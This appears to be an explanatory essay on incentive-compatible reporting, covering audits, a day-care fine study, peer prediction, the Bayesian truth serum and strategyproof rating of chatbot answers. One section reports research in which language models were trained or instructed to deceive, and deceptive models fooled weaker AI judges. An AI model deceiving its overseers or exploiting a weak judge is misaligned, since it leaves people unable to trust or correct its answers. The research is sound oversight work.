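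Auditing with equal probability is best because every lie that clears the threshold wins the same benefit. If the agency audits 30% of people who report an addiction and 10% of people who report a disability, a liar will report a disability. If it audits 20% of both groups, neither lie is safer.

The policy has two exceptions. The agency should never audit a report that must be true, for instance because the applicant's records qualify her whatever she says, and it should always audit an applicant's report if nobody with her records could truthfully make it.

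Suppose a lie gains 1 if it isn't audited and incurs a fine of 5 if it is. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of an audit is below 1 in 6. If an agency can audit 20 reports and 100 honest reports look suspicious, a lone liar has just under a 20% chance of being audited and loses about 0.19 on average. But if 300 people lie at once, there are 400 suspicious reports, the chance of an audit drops to 5%, and each liar gains 0.7 on average. The policy is incentive compatible but not strategyproof, and it has a bad equilibrium in which everyone who could gain by lying does so.

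Estornell and colleagues set this possibility aside by considering one liar at a time. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) accounts for it by deriving audit policies on the assumption that participants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. However, it takes the scoring rule as given and leaves open what to do when audits are unreliable.

Scarce benefits are harder to protect. If 200 households apply for 50 flats, nobody knows in advance what score will be enough, and when the agency catches a liar the flat goes to the next household in line. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even with four applicants, if the scoring rule is complicated enough. A simple substitute is to audit the top 50 at random. Compared with the best policy, this increases the most anyone can gain by lying by no more than

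1 − (1 + fine) × audits ÷ flats

or by nothing, if that figure is negative. With 10 audits and a fine equal to the value of a flat, the limit is 0.6 of a flat, which isn't very reassuring. With a fine of four flats it is zero, and nobody gains by lying. Few homeless households could pay such a fine, of course.

### A fine that made parents later

In Becker's theory, a new penalty may be too small to matter, but it can't make an offence more common if nothing else changes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a case in which a penalty apparently did. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, then withdrew it twelve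 weeks later. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

More frequent checks would have made no difference, because the teachers already saw every late parent. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty. The contract had said nothing about lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. If a mother thought one more late arrival carried a 1% chance of expulsion, and expulsion would be as bad for her as losing 3,000 shekels, being late had an expected cost of 30 shekels. After the centres introduced the fine, she expected to lose only 10. When they withdrew it, she had no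 reason to start worrying about expulsion again.

They also offer a moral explanation. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This explains less well what happened after the fine ended, unless people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

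The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the experiment hard to believe. A blog post, *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, quotes his complaint that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism. In a short unpublished note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) report repeating the experiment at ten centres with some changes Rubinstein had suggested. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose a little further after the fine ended. This time they had data on each family, which showed a larger increase among families who had often been late before.

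Laboratory evidence is more mixed. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task they could then leave to a partner. Fines payable to the partner had no effect on average performance, but considerate people did less of their share and selfish people did more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that it no longer looked like compensation, considerate people became more likely to do the work.

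A tiny penalty can also deter far more than Becker's arithmetic suggests. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, gave online workers a chance to earn an extra 50 cents by misreporting what was in effect a coin flip. With no audits, 24% of them cheated. With a 1% chance of losing $1, which reduces the expected gain from cheating by only one cent, 15% cheated, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). With a 10% chance of losing $1, 10% cheated. Small rewards for honesty did not help, and when honest workers had a 10% chance of a $1 bonus, 34% cheated.

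Unlike the day-care parents, Henderson's workers had no earlier, vaguer threat for the penalty to replace. A lender whose applicants fear some unspecified trouble if they lie should therefore be wary of announcing a $20 charge for false statements, because they may conclude that lying costs only $20. The day-care parents who paid the fine also kept the benefit of coming late, since the teacher still looked after the child. In the models of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti and of Estornell and colleagues, cheats who get caught always lose the loan or benefit they were after. A lender that charges a borrower $20 but lets her keep a loan she got by lying is selling her the right to lie. It would do better to cancel the loan, and to add a fine only if losing the loan isn't enough to deter her at the audit rate it can afford. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made the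 parents arrive on time.

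## How can honest answers be rewarded when nobody knows the right one?

A designer who can't check people's answers against the truth can still compare them with one another. An auditor can check a claim about savings against a bank statement, but there is no such record to check when a buyer says that a blender is disappointing, or when a rater says that one chatbot's explanation is clearer than another's. Sometimes the truth exists but is too expensive to find, or comes out too late to affect anyone's pay.

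Paying people for agreeing, the obvious approach, can fail to reward honesty even when everyone else is honest. Suppose half of all blender models are good and half are poor, and that 85% of buyers like a good one and 45% like a poor one. Nora's blender disappoints her. She now suspects it is a poor model, but still thinks there is a 54% chance the next buyer will like it. If the shop pays her for matching the next review, she will say she liked hers.

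### Turning a review into a forecast

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) use these numbers to illustrate a better method, which they named peer prediction. The shop converts Nora's review into a forecast of another buyer's review and pays her according to how well it predicts that review. It scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the review the other buyer actually left. Logarithmic scores are negative, and a better forecast scores closer to zero.

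The shop calculates that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being pleased if Nora's blender disappointed her, and a 71% chance if she liked it. If she admits her disappointment, her expected score is

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

If she pretends to be pleased, the shop makes the wrong forecast for her, and she expects

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Nora doesn't have to do this arithmetic. If she trusts the shop to do it and expects the other buyer to be honest, she does best by being honest too. The shop can add a constant to every score so that nobody has to pay, and multiply the scores to make them worth more.

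The shop may have to multiply the scores by a large factor. A buyer who never opens the box does best by writing a good review, which has an expected score of −0.656. Trying the blender and reporting honestly raises the expected score to −0.632. If trying it takes $1 worth of effort, the shop has to pay more than $41 a point to make the effort worthwhile. At that rate, the payment for a good review differs by about $37 depending on one other buyer's review. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each review against several others and averaging the results, which removes some of this luck.

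The shop also has to know how often good and poor blenders please people, and Nora has to agree with its figures. If she knows that the next reviewer likes everything, she may prefer the forecast that a good review from her would produce. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past reviews and letting raters report such private knowledge separately.

### The Bayesian truth serum

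In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that doesn't require the designer to know these figures. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a forecast of how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average forecast of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People therefore do well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A second score rewards accurate forecasts.

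Suppose thousands of people buy Nora's blender and all of them answer honestly. Those who liked it forecast that 71% of buyers will like it, and those who didn't forecast 54%. The scores depend on which kind of blender it is:

| | Share who liked it | Average forecast of that share | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 85% | 68% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| Poor model | 45% | 61% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

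After her disappointment, Nora thinks there is a 21% chance that the model is good. Saying "bad" earns her an average of 0.21 × (−0.73) + 0.79 × 0.38, or about 0.15, while saying "good" loses her about 0.19. She treats her own experience as evidence about other people's, so she expects 46% of buyers to be disappointed, while the pleased buyers expect only 29%. She therefore thinks bad reviews will probably be more common than the group predicts.

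The method still assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about blenders and differs only in their later experiences. It also assumes that they can turn those beliefs into good forecasts.

In a study published in 2012, Prelec and two colleagues tried the serum on a subject that people have reason to lie about. They asked psychologists at American universities whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised one group a donation to charity that depended on how truthful their answers were according to the serum, and the other group a donation with no such condition.

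The average admission rate was 36.6% with the serum and 33.0% without it. Admissions of stopping data collection early, after getting the desired result, rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). The serum tended to increase admissions more for practices that respondents thought less defensible, as one would expect if those are the ones people hide. Stopping early was an exception, since most who admitted it thought it defensible.

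However, the respondents got only a link to an article about the formula, without the details. The survey suggests that people admit more when they believe a formula rewards honesty and a charity will get less money if they lie. It doesn't show what they would do if they understood the formula and wanted the money for themselves.

### When everyone agrees on a useless answer

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues showed people exactly what each answer would pay. They recruited 1,988 online workers to play children visiting a house on Halloween. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type of house and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player based on that player's answer and the others' answers.

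In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. A round was worth $1.50 to a player if she and a randomly chosen partner both said M&M's, $1.20 if both said gummy bears, and much less if they disagreed. Her bonus was the average over the rounds. Honesty was an equilibrium worth $0.91 a round, but so was always saying M&M's, at $1.50. The share of games in which everybody always said M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everybody honest.

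Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports no longer depend on what anyone saw. When the two kinds of agreement paid the same, players in 36% of games still settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common overall.

The researchers then tried to make unanimity unattractive. Under one rule for groups of four, honest play was worth $0.50 a round and unanimity only $0.15. Fewer than 2% of games became unanimous, but none settled on honesty. Another rule removed the unanimous equilibria but was no more successful. When the clown paid players $0.90 a round whatever they said, two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

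This is a serious result for anyone who plans to use peer prediction on people, but the game's design favoured flat pay. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, whereas a reviewer has to use the blender, and flat pay gives her no reason to. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than scheming. Their players also faced the same partners every round and saw a summary of the others' claims, which made it easier to settle on a common answer.

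*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) points out that early peer prediction designs often paid more for a useless answer than for an honest one. One solution, which builds on 2013 work by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, is to ask people several similar questions. The designer pays two people for agreeing on the same question and deducts money if their answers to different questions also agree.

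With the Halloween sweets, two honest children agree 63% of the time at the same house and 50.5% of the time at different, randomly chosen houses. If each agreement is worth $1, an honest child earns 63 − 50.5 = 12.5 cents on average. Children who always say "M&M's" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

A more general version pays each person an amount equal to the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. This amount is zero if either person ignores what she saw. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) builds on this idea and aims for payments that make honesty the best choice whatever the other person does, and strictly better than a useless answer if the other person is honest. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant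 Number of Tasks* (2019) explains that people don't have to forecast anyone's answers or share the same starting beliefs.

These designs depend on people having nothing to coordinate on except what they learn by doing the task. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) assumes that a participant knows only that and the type of task. Suppose two people are rating chatbot answers, half of which are long, and both call the long ones good and the short ones bad without reading them. They always agree about the same answer and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 50 cents. If honest raters agree only as often as the honest children do, the lazy ones earn four times as much. The payments reward raters for agreeing more often about the same answer than about different ones, which they can do by judging length alone.

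### Scoring language models without an answer key

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. AI laboratories often have one model grade another's answers, but a strong model may be able to fool a weaker judge. Qiu and colleagues instead have the weaker model predict what one model will say, with and without seeing another model's answer.

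They call the models under test participants and the weaker model the expert. For each question, the procedure goes like this:

1. Every participant answers the question.
2. The procedure picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. The expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The program records the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
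4. The program repeats the measurement with the source's answers removed.
5. The source earns the log of the first probability minus the log of the second.

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the scores each participant receives as a source. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 2% without seeing the source's answer and 8% after reading it. The source scores ln 0.08 − ln 0.02 = 1.39. A misleading answer that cut the probability to 1% would have scored −0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so their probabilities are tiny, but the program can subtract the logarithms in the same way.

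The expert never has to decide whether an answer is right. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict even mistaken answers, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

Subtracting the second logarithm also avoids rewarding participants for all giving the same useless answer. If everyone always says "I don't know", the expert can predict the target perfectly without help, so every source earns zero. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) achieves the same result with a different method. It identifies only one earlier mechanism that does so without asking several similar questions, by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, whose work Qiu and colleagues adapted.

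### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers the participants might privately hold. Under this assumption, there is an equilibrium in which participants give their real answers and experts state their real probabilities. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

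Honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason that it was best for Nora. The source can't affect the expert's unaided forecast, so it can only try to improve the forecast the expert makes after seeing its answer. The expert takes that answer at face value, so a false answer leads to a worse forecast on average than an honest one, or at best an equally good one. Participants earn nothing as targets, so they don't gain by making themselves easy to predict. Experts earn the log of the probabilities they state, which is a proper scoring rule, so they expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

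The second part of the theorem matters because in the Halloween sweets example, honesty was an equilibrium but a useless answer earned a higher reward. An honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and no distortion of either answer can increase it. Participants who could choose an equilibrium together would therefore have no reason to abandon honesty, although another equilibrium can tie with it. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, they would all score as well as before. But a model in training doesn't choose between equilibria. It becomes more likely to give answers that scored well against the models around it, so it could still end up in a worse equilibrium.

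The second theorem drops the shared prior, which Qiu and colleagues call the biggest barrier to using the method. It assumes that the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from one population, and it limits how strongly they can disagree. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so that with probability 1 − δ nobody can expect to gain more than ε by lying. The numbers of experts (m) and participants (n) must both be at least

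(16(I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε + |A| ÷ δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 experts and the same number of participants. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it gives roughly 1.6 million of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But the main training experiment used only four participants and one expert, so its results have to be judged without relying on the formula.

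### What happened in the experiments

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first made it deceptive by training it on 50,000 false but convincing answers. To repair it, they ran peer prediction on four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, with a model of 0.135 billion parameters as the expert. They then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 of these pairs to favour the high-scoring answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

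The training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than training on an AI judge's grades, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

They then tested whether they could use the scores to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. They instructed copies of the same model to be honest or deceptive, and varied the sizes of the experts and judges. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's grades were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and it tended to work better as the size gap widened.

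Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out most of the answer alone, so it learns little from the source. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does more damage. The pattern also appeared with a model that was not instructed to deceive but had learnt to mislead people through RLHF, the training on human comparisons used for many chatbots.

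The method is unreliable on single questions. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert and 3-billion-parameter participants, but on only 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants from the same family.

A large judge can also be better at picking out correct answers. In another test, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.19 for peer prediction with its best expert, which had 0.5 billion parameters. When peer prediction used a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A laboratory with a strong judge it can trust should probably use it. Peer prediction is more attractive when no such judge exists, though a run takes about 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10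 to 30 for a judge.

The results also depend on how many participants are deceptive. In the training experiment, three of the four participants had no instruction to deceive. In a separate test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better than the honest ones. A much smaller expert worked better against deceptive majorities, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

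### When everyone makes the same mistake

Peer prediction rewards participants for saying what they believe, even if they all believe something false. Sometimes a minority knows the right answer. Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra. Many who answer Canberra also know that others will say Sydney, so the average forecast might be 75% for Sydney and 25% for Canberra. Under Prelec's formula, "Canberra" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 and "Sydney" scores −0.22. As Gao and colleagues mention, Prelec and Sebastian Seung used the truth serum in 2006 to look for right answers even when most people were wrong.

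If nobody knows that Canberra is the capital, comparing answers won't reveal it. Worse, training on peer prediction scores could push a model away from a right answer that it had found alone. Suppose the other models all answer "Sydney", and the expert gives this a probability of 95%. If the source answers "Canberra", the expert might lower that probability to 80%, and the source would score ln(0.80 ÷ 0.95) = −0.17. If the source answered "Sydney" and the probability rose to 97%, it would score 0.02. The source might score better with a fuller answer explaining that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, since this could help the expert predict the other answers. Qiu and colleagues have this kind of help in mind, but it works only if the source has learned about the mistake and a weak expert can use the explanation.

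The researchers checked whether their method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They mixed models from three families, and in some tests used equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and small experts still did well. But the researchers had told the deceptive models to give false answers, and different models don't necessarily lie in the same way. Honest models from different companies may have learnt the same error from the same web pages. The second theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns whether models report their own answers, not whether those answers are true.

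The results by subject give some reason for concern. Average peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematical subjects, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so models tended to score higher where they were less accurate. Shared mistakes could explain this, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. The same test could expose some mistakes that the models share, but it can't show whether they also share mistakes on questions too hard for anyone to check, where peer prediction is most needed.

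## Can people be given a reason to rate AI answers honestly?

Peer prediction pays people for their reports and assumes that they don't care how the designer uses those reports. People who rate a chatbot's answers may care a great deal, because their ratings shape how it will talk to them and to everyone else. A rater with strong views on politics or medicine can try to move the chatbot's answers toward those views by rating dishonestly.

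Suppose five people tell a company how many sentences of safety advice a chatbot should add to its medical answers. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the company uses the mean, which is 4. If the last person asks for 16 instead of 6, the mean rises to 6, the number she wanted. The median, or middle value, would stay at 4 whether she asked for 6, 16 or 1,000. She could change it only by asking for fewer than 4, which would lower it.

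Whether a rating is honest depends on why the company wants it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. If they extend the designers' judgement, an honest rater applies the company's guidelines even where she disagrees with them. If they supply evidence about some fact, she reports what she believes. If they have authority to decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the public, she reports what she wants. A company can sometimes check a rating against its guidelines or the facts, but it can't look up what someone wants, so exaggeration is hardest to catch when raters have authority.

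### How one rater can steer a chatbot

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want different things. Each rater gives a weight to each feature of an answer, such as its warmth. The company estimates these weights from the rater's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the chatbot to maximise the raters' average satisfaction.

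Raters in this model never state a number, but they can still exaggerate. Someone with a mild preference for warm answers might pick the warmer of two answers 73% of the time. If she picks it every time, the company infers a much stronger preference.

In one of their examples, two raters each care about a different feature of a chatbot's answers. We can call the raters Ines and Omar, and the features rigour and warmth. The chatbot can adopt one of two styles. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, and style B scores 0.75 on rigour and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the company chooses A, because its total value to them is 1 and B's is 0.75. If Ines pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes rigour, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and its total falls to 0.5. The company then chooses B, and Ines gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works if the company instead chooses the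 style that is best for the least satisfied rater.

A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, while an eleventh wants only to see her employer mentioned. The chatbot can give accurate answers, which score 1 on accuracy, or inaccurate ones, which score 1.1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about, and 0.1 on mentions of the employer. The eleventh rater pretends to give bullet points a weight of 10. The inaccurate answers now seem worth 11 and the accurate ones 10, so the company picks answers whose true worth is 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. This can happen only if the method lets one person's weight outweigh ten others' and the liar knows roughly what the others want.

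### Why every safe rule has a bad case

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any training method that nobody can manipulate can produce a chatbot that provides only 1/k of the satisfaction the best chatbot would, where k is the number of raters.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, a strategyproof voting rule must have a dictator, one fixed voter whose favourite always wins.

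The proof turns an election into a rating problem by treating candidates as possible answers and voters as raters. Each rater gets a satisfaction of 1 from her favourite answer, just under 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater's preferences or always choose between the same two answers.

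Both methods can choose very poor answers. Suppose there are 100 raters and the method uses only the first rater's ranking, which puts answer A first and B second. The other 99 like B best and A least. The method chooses A, which gives a total satisfaction of about 1, when B would have given almost 100. A method limited to two answers does even worse if everybody dislikes both.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in the worst case. If each of the 100 raters has a different favourite but they all have the same second choice, no dictator would pick that second choice, even though it would satisfy everyone almost completely.

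### The median as a remedy

The theorem allows raters to rank the options in any order. The five people choosing an amount of safety advice had more limited preferences, because each had an ideal number and liked other numbers less the further they were from it. When preferences are limited in this way, choosing the median is strategyproof and makes nobody a dictator.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to chatbots with many features. Their method, the pessimistic median, has five steps:

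1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, using only her own comparisons.
2. Work out how far off each estimate could be. The margin shrinks as a rater makes more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each way the chatbot could behave using whichever plausible medians are least favourable to it.
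5. Choose the behaviour with the best of these scores.

The fourth step makes the method pessimistic, which keeps the company from choosing a behaviour that looks good only because there is little data on it.

Raters gain nothing by lying. Suppose first that the company knows everyone's reported weights exactly. The chatbot then shows as much as possible of any feature whose median weight is positive, and as little as possible if the median is negative. A rater who likes warmth already gets what she wants if the median for warmth is positive. If it is negative, her weight is already above the median, so claiming to like warmth even more won't change it.

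This argument assumes that the company can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Ines could gain by lying because more rigour meant less warmth. If the company could have offered 0.75 on rigour and 0.5 on warmth, she would have had no reason to lie. Real features often conflict. For example, a brief answer can't also be exhaustive. The method also assumes that the company knows which features matter and that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them.

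With real data the estimates contain errors, which can shift a median and reopen a small opportunity to lie. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater gains no more from lying than

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) ÷ n)

where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, d is the number of features and k is the number of raters. The factor κ is larger when a rater's questions say little about some of the ways the chatbot could behave. Four times as many comparisons, with equally good coverage, would halve this limit.

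The drawback is that the chatbot may satisfy people less than the best one would. Part of this loss comes from using medians instead of averages. Adding raters reduces that part if opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but may not if they are lopsided. For example, 60 of 100 raters might slightly dislike plain-language summaries and give them a weight of −1, while 40 who struggle with long texts give them a weight of 10. The average weight is 3.4, but the median is −1, so the chatbot drops the summaries, and recruiting more raters from the same population wouldn't change that.

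The rest of the loss comes from errors in the estimates, and its upper limit grows in proportion to k ÷ √n. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that limit the same. Actual losses may be smaller, but the case for the method is mathematical and doesn't show how it would perform with real raters.

### Counting votes instead of strengths

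Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than these results suggest. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider raters who always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Their choices don't show how strong a preference is, so raters can't exaggerate it. If users later ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw, the trained model affects everyone's satisfaction just as a lottery would if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed her choice. When 60 of 100 raters prefer a brief answer, the lottery gives it 60% of the time. If one of those 60 lies, the share falls to 59%, so she only makes the answer she prefers less likely.

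Whether a rater gains by lying therefore depends partly on how the company uses the votes. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on comparisons often works like a Borda count, in which an answer earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. If the company always uses the answer with the most points, a rater can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last, below answers she likes even less. In the lottery, the same lie hurts her because it makes those worse answers more common.

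The lottery can still treat a minority badly, for the same reason as the median does. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far it can fall short of the best total when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly disagrees. They also applied the lottery to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and, from 2,387 people, chatbot answers. In all four cases it lost only a limited share of the best achievable total, because such extreme disagreements didn't arise. Some of the people who judged chatbot answers were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

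### Charging people for their influence

Payments are another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, is the one that kept Alice honest about the meeting day by charging her an amount equal to the loss her participation caused the others.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt it for groups that share the cost of training one model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Suppose three hospitals value three possible styles as follows:

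| | Brief | Balanced | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| East | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| West | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 11 |

The provider trains the balanced model. Without North, it would have trained the thorough one, which is worth 11 to East and West together. The balanced model is worth only 9 to them, so North pays 2 and has a net gain of 4. If North claims that the brief model is worth 14 to it, the total for that model rises to 16 and the provider trains it. North gets its favourite, which is actually worth 9 to it, but East and West now get 2 instead of 11, so North pays 9 and gains nothing.

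The rule works because North's net gain equals the chosen model's true total minus 11, a number North can't affect, as long as the others are honest. North therefore does best when the provider finds the model with the highest true total. Honesty remains North's best reply to whatever the others report, even if they lie.

Sun and colleagues show that without payments, nearly any group that prefers some answers to others can gain by understating how much it values the answer it likes least. In one of their tests with Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a simulated group that wanted harmless answers shared a model with a group that wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better if it lied by overstating its size or by taking a more extreme position against the other group than it really held. With payments, honesty was the better choice in every case the researchers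 reported.

To calculate these charges, the provider has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest either stopping the extra runs early or comparing versions saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but weakens the guarantee. The charges also protect only against groups that lie alone. If East and West each claim that the thorough model is worth 20 to them, the provider trains it, and neither hospital pays anything because the other's claim would have been enough to get it chosen. East ends up with 6 instead of a net 4, and West with 5 instead of 4.

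Unlike these hospitals, paid raters receive money from the company. It could offer each rater a fixed fee and deduct the charge without changing the incentive. But it would need an extra training run for every rater, and each rater would have to put a money value on how the chatbot behaves, so VCG makes more sense for a few large customers than for thousands of raters.

### Paying raters to pay attention

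There is little evidence that raters steer chatbots in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue from constructed examples, and Sun and colleagues simulated the liars in their experiments. Steering would also be hard to spot, because a rater who exaggerates looks just like one with strong opinions. But a rater who is one of thousands has little influence, and so little reason to try. A company has a much clearer motive to manipulate the votes that decide its model's place in a public ranking.

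Unreliable rating is much better documented. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise. Its model assumes that raters are tired or careless rather than scheming. With some probability a rater reads both answers properly, and otherwise she picks one at random.

A company can check raters by having an expert rate the same answers, but it needs many comparisons because careful people also disagree. If 55% of people prefer one answer to another, two careful raters agree on it only 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a company would have to inspect at least 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to judge that rater reliably. They point out that a company doing that much checking might as well hire the experts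 to do the rating.

One proposal is to show raters some questions twice. If careful raters contradict themselves 5% of the time, someone who reads every question will give matching answers on 95 of 100 repeats. Someone who reads only 80% of them and guesses on the rest will match on about 86. This check works even for people with unusual tastes, but it can't detect a consistent liar or a lazy rater who always picks the longer answer.

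The company can then tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under both, the company does worse than if it could observe effort directly. With a hundred times as many checks, this gap shrinks to about a hundredth of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under a tenth with a bonus. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also ties pay to quality, which the company measures with test questions.

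None of this rewards a careful rater for telling the truth about what she prefers. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan aim to reward both effort and truthfulness. Their paper is a research plan that defines three properties a good payment scheme should have and proposes a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) has a firmer result for a form of peer prediction that pays raters when their comparisons match. This gives raters a reason to be honest if each honest comparison is more likely to agree with another rater's than to disagree. That condition may not hold for a rater with unusual tastes.

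Honest ratings are harder to get from chatbot users, because the company doesn't pay them and can't choose their questions. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time and careless ones pick at random, a user who chooses it 60% of the time over many comparisons is probably paying attention about half the time. The company can then discard the ratings of users who seem careless. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

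This form of the method requires the company to know how often attentive users prefer the stronger model, because a 60% rate could also come from a fully attentive user if the stronger model wins only 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating the true rate by having experts label a few dozen examples. Even with that estimate, someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style will look careless, and a user with an agenda may look attentive.

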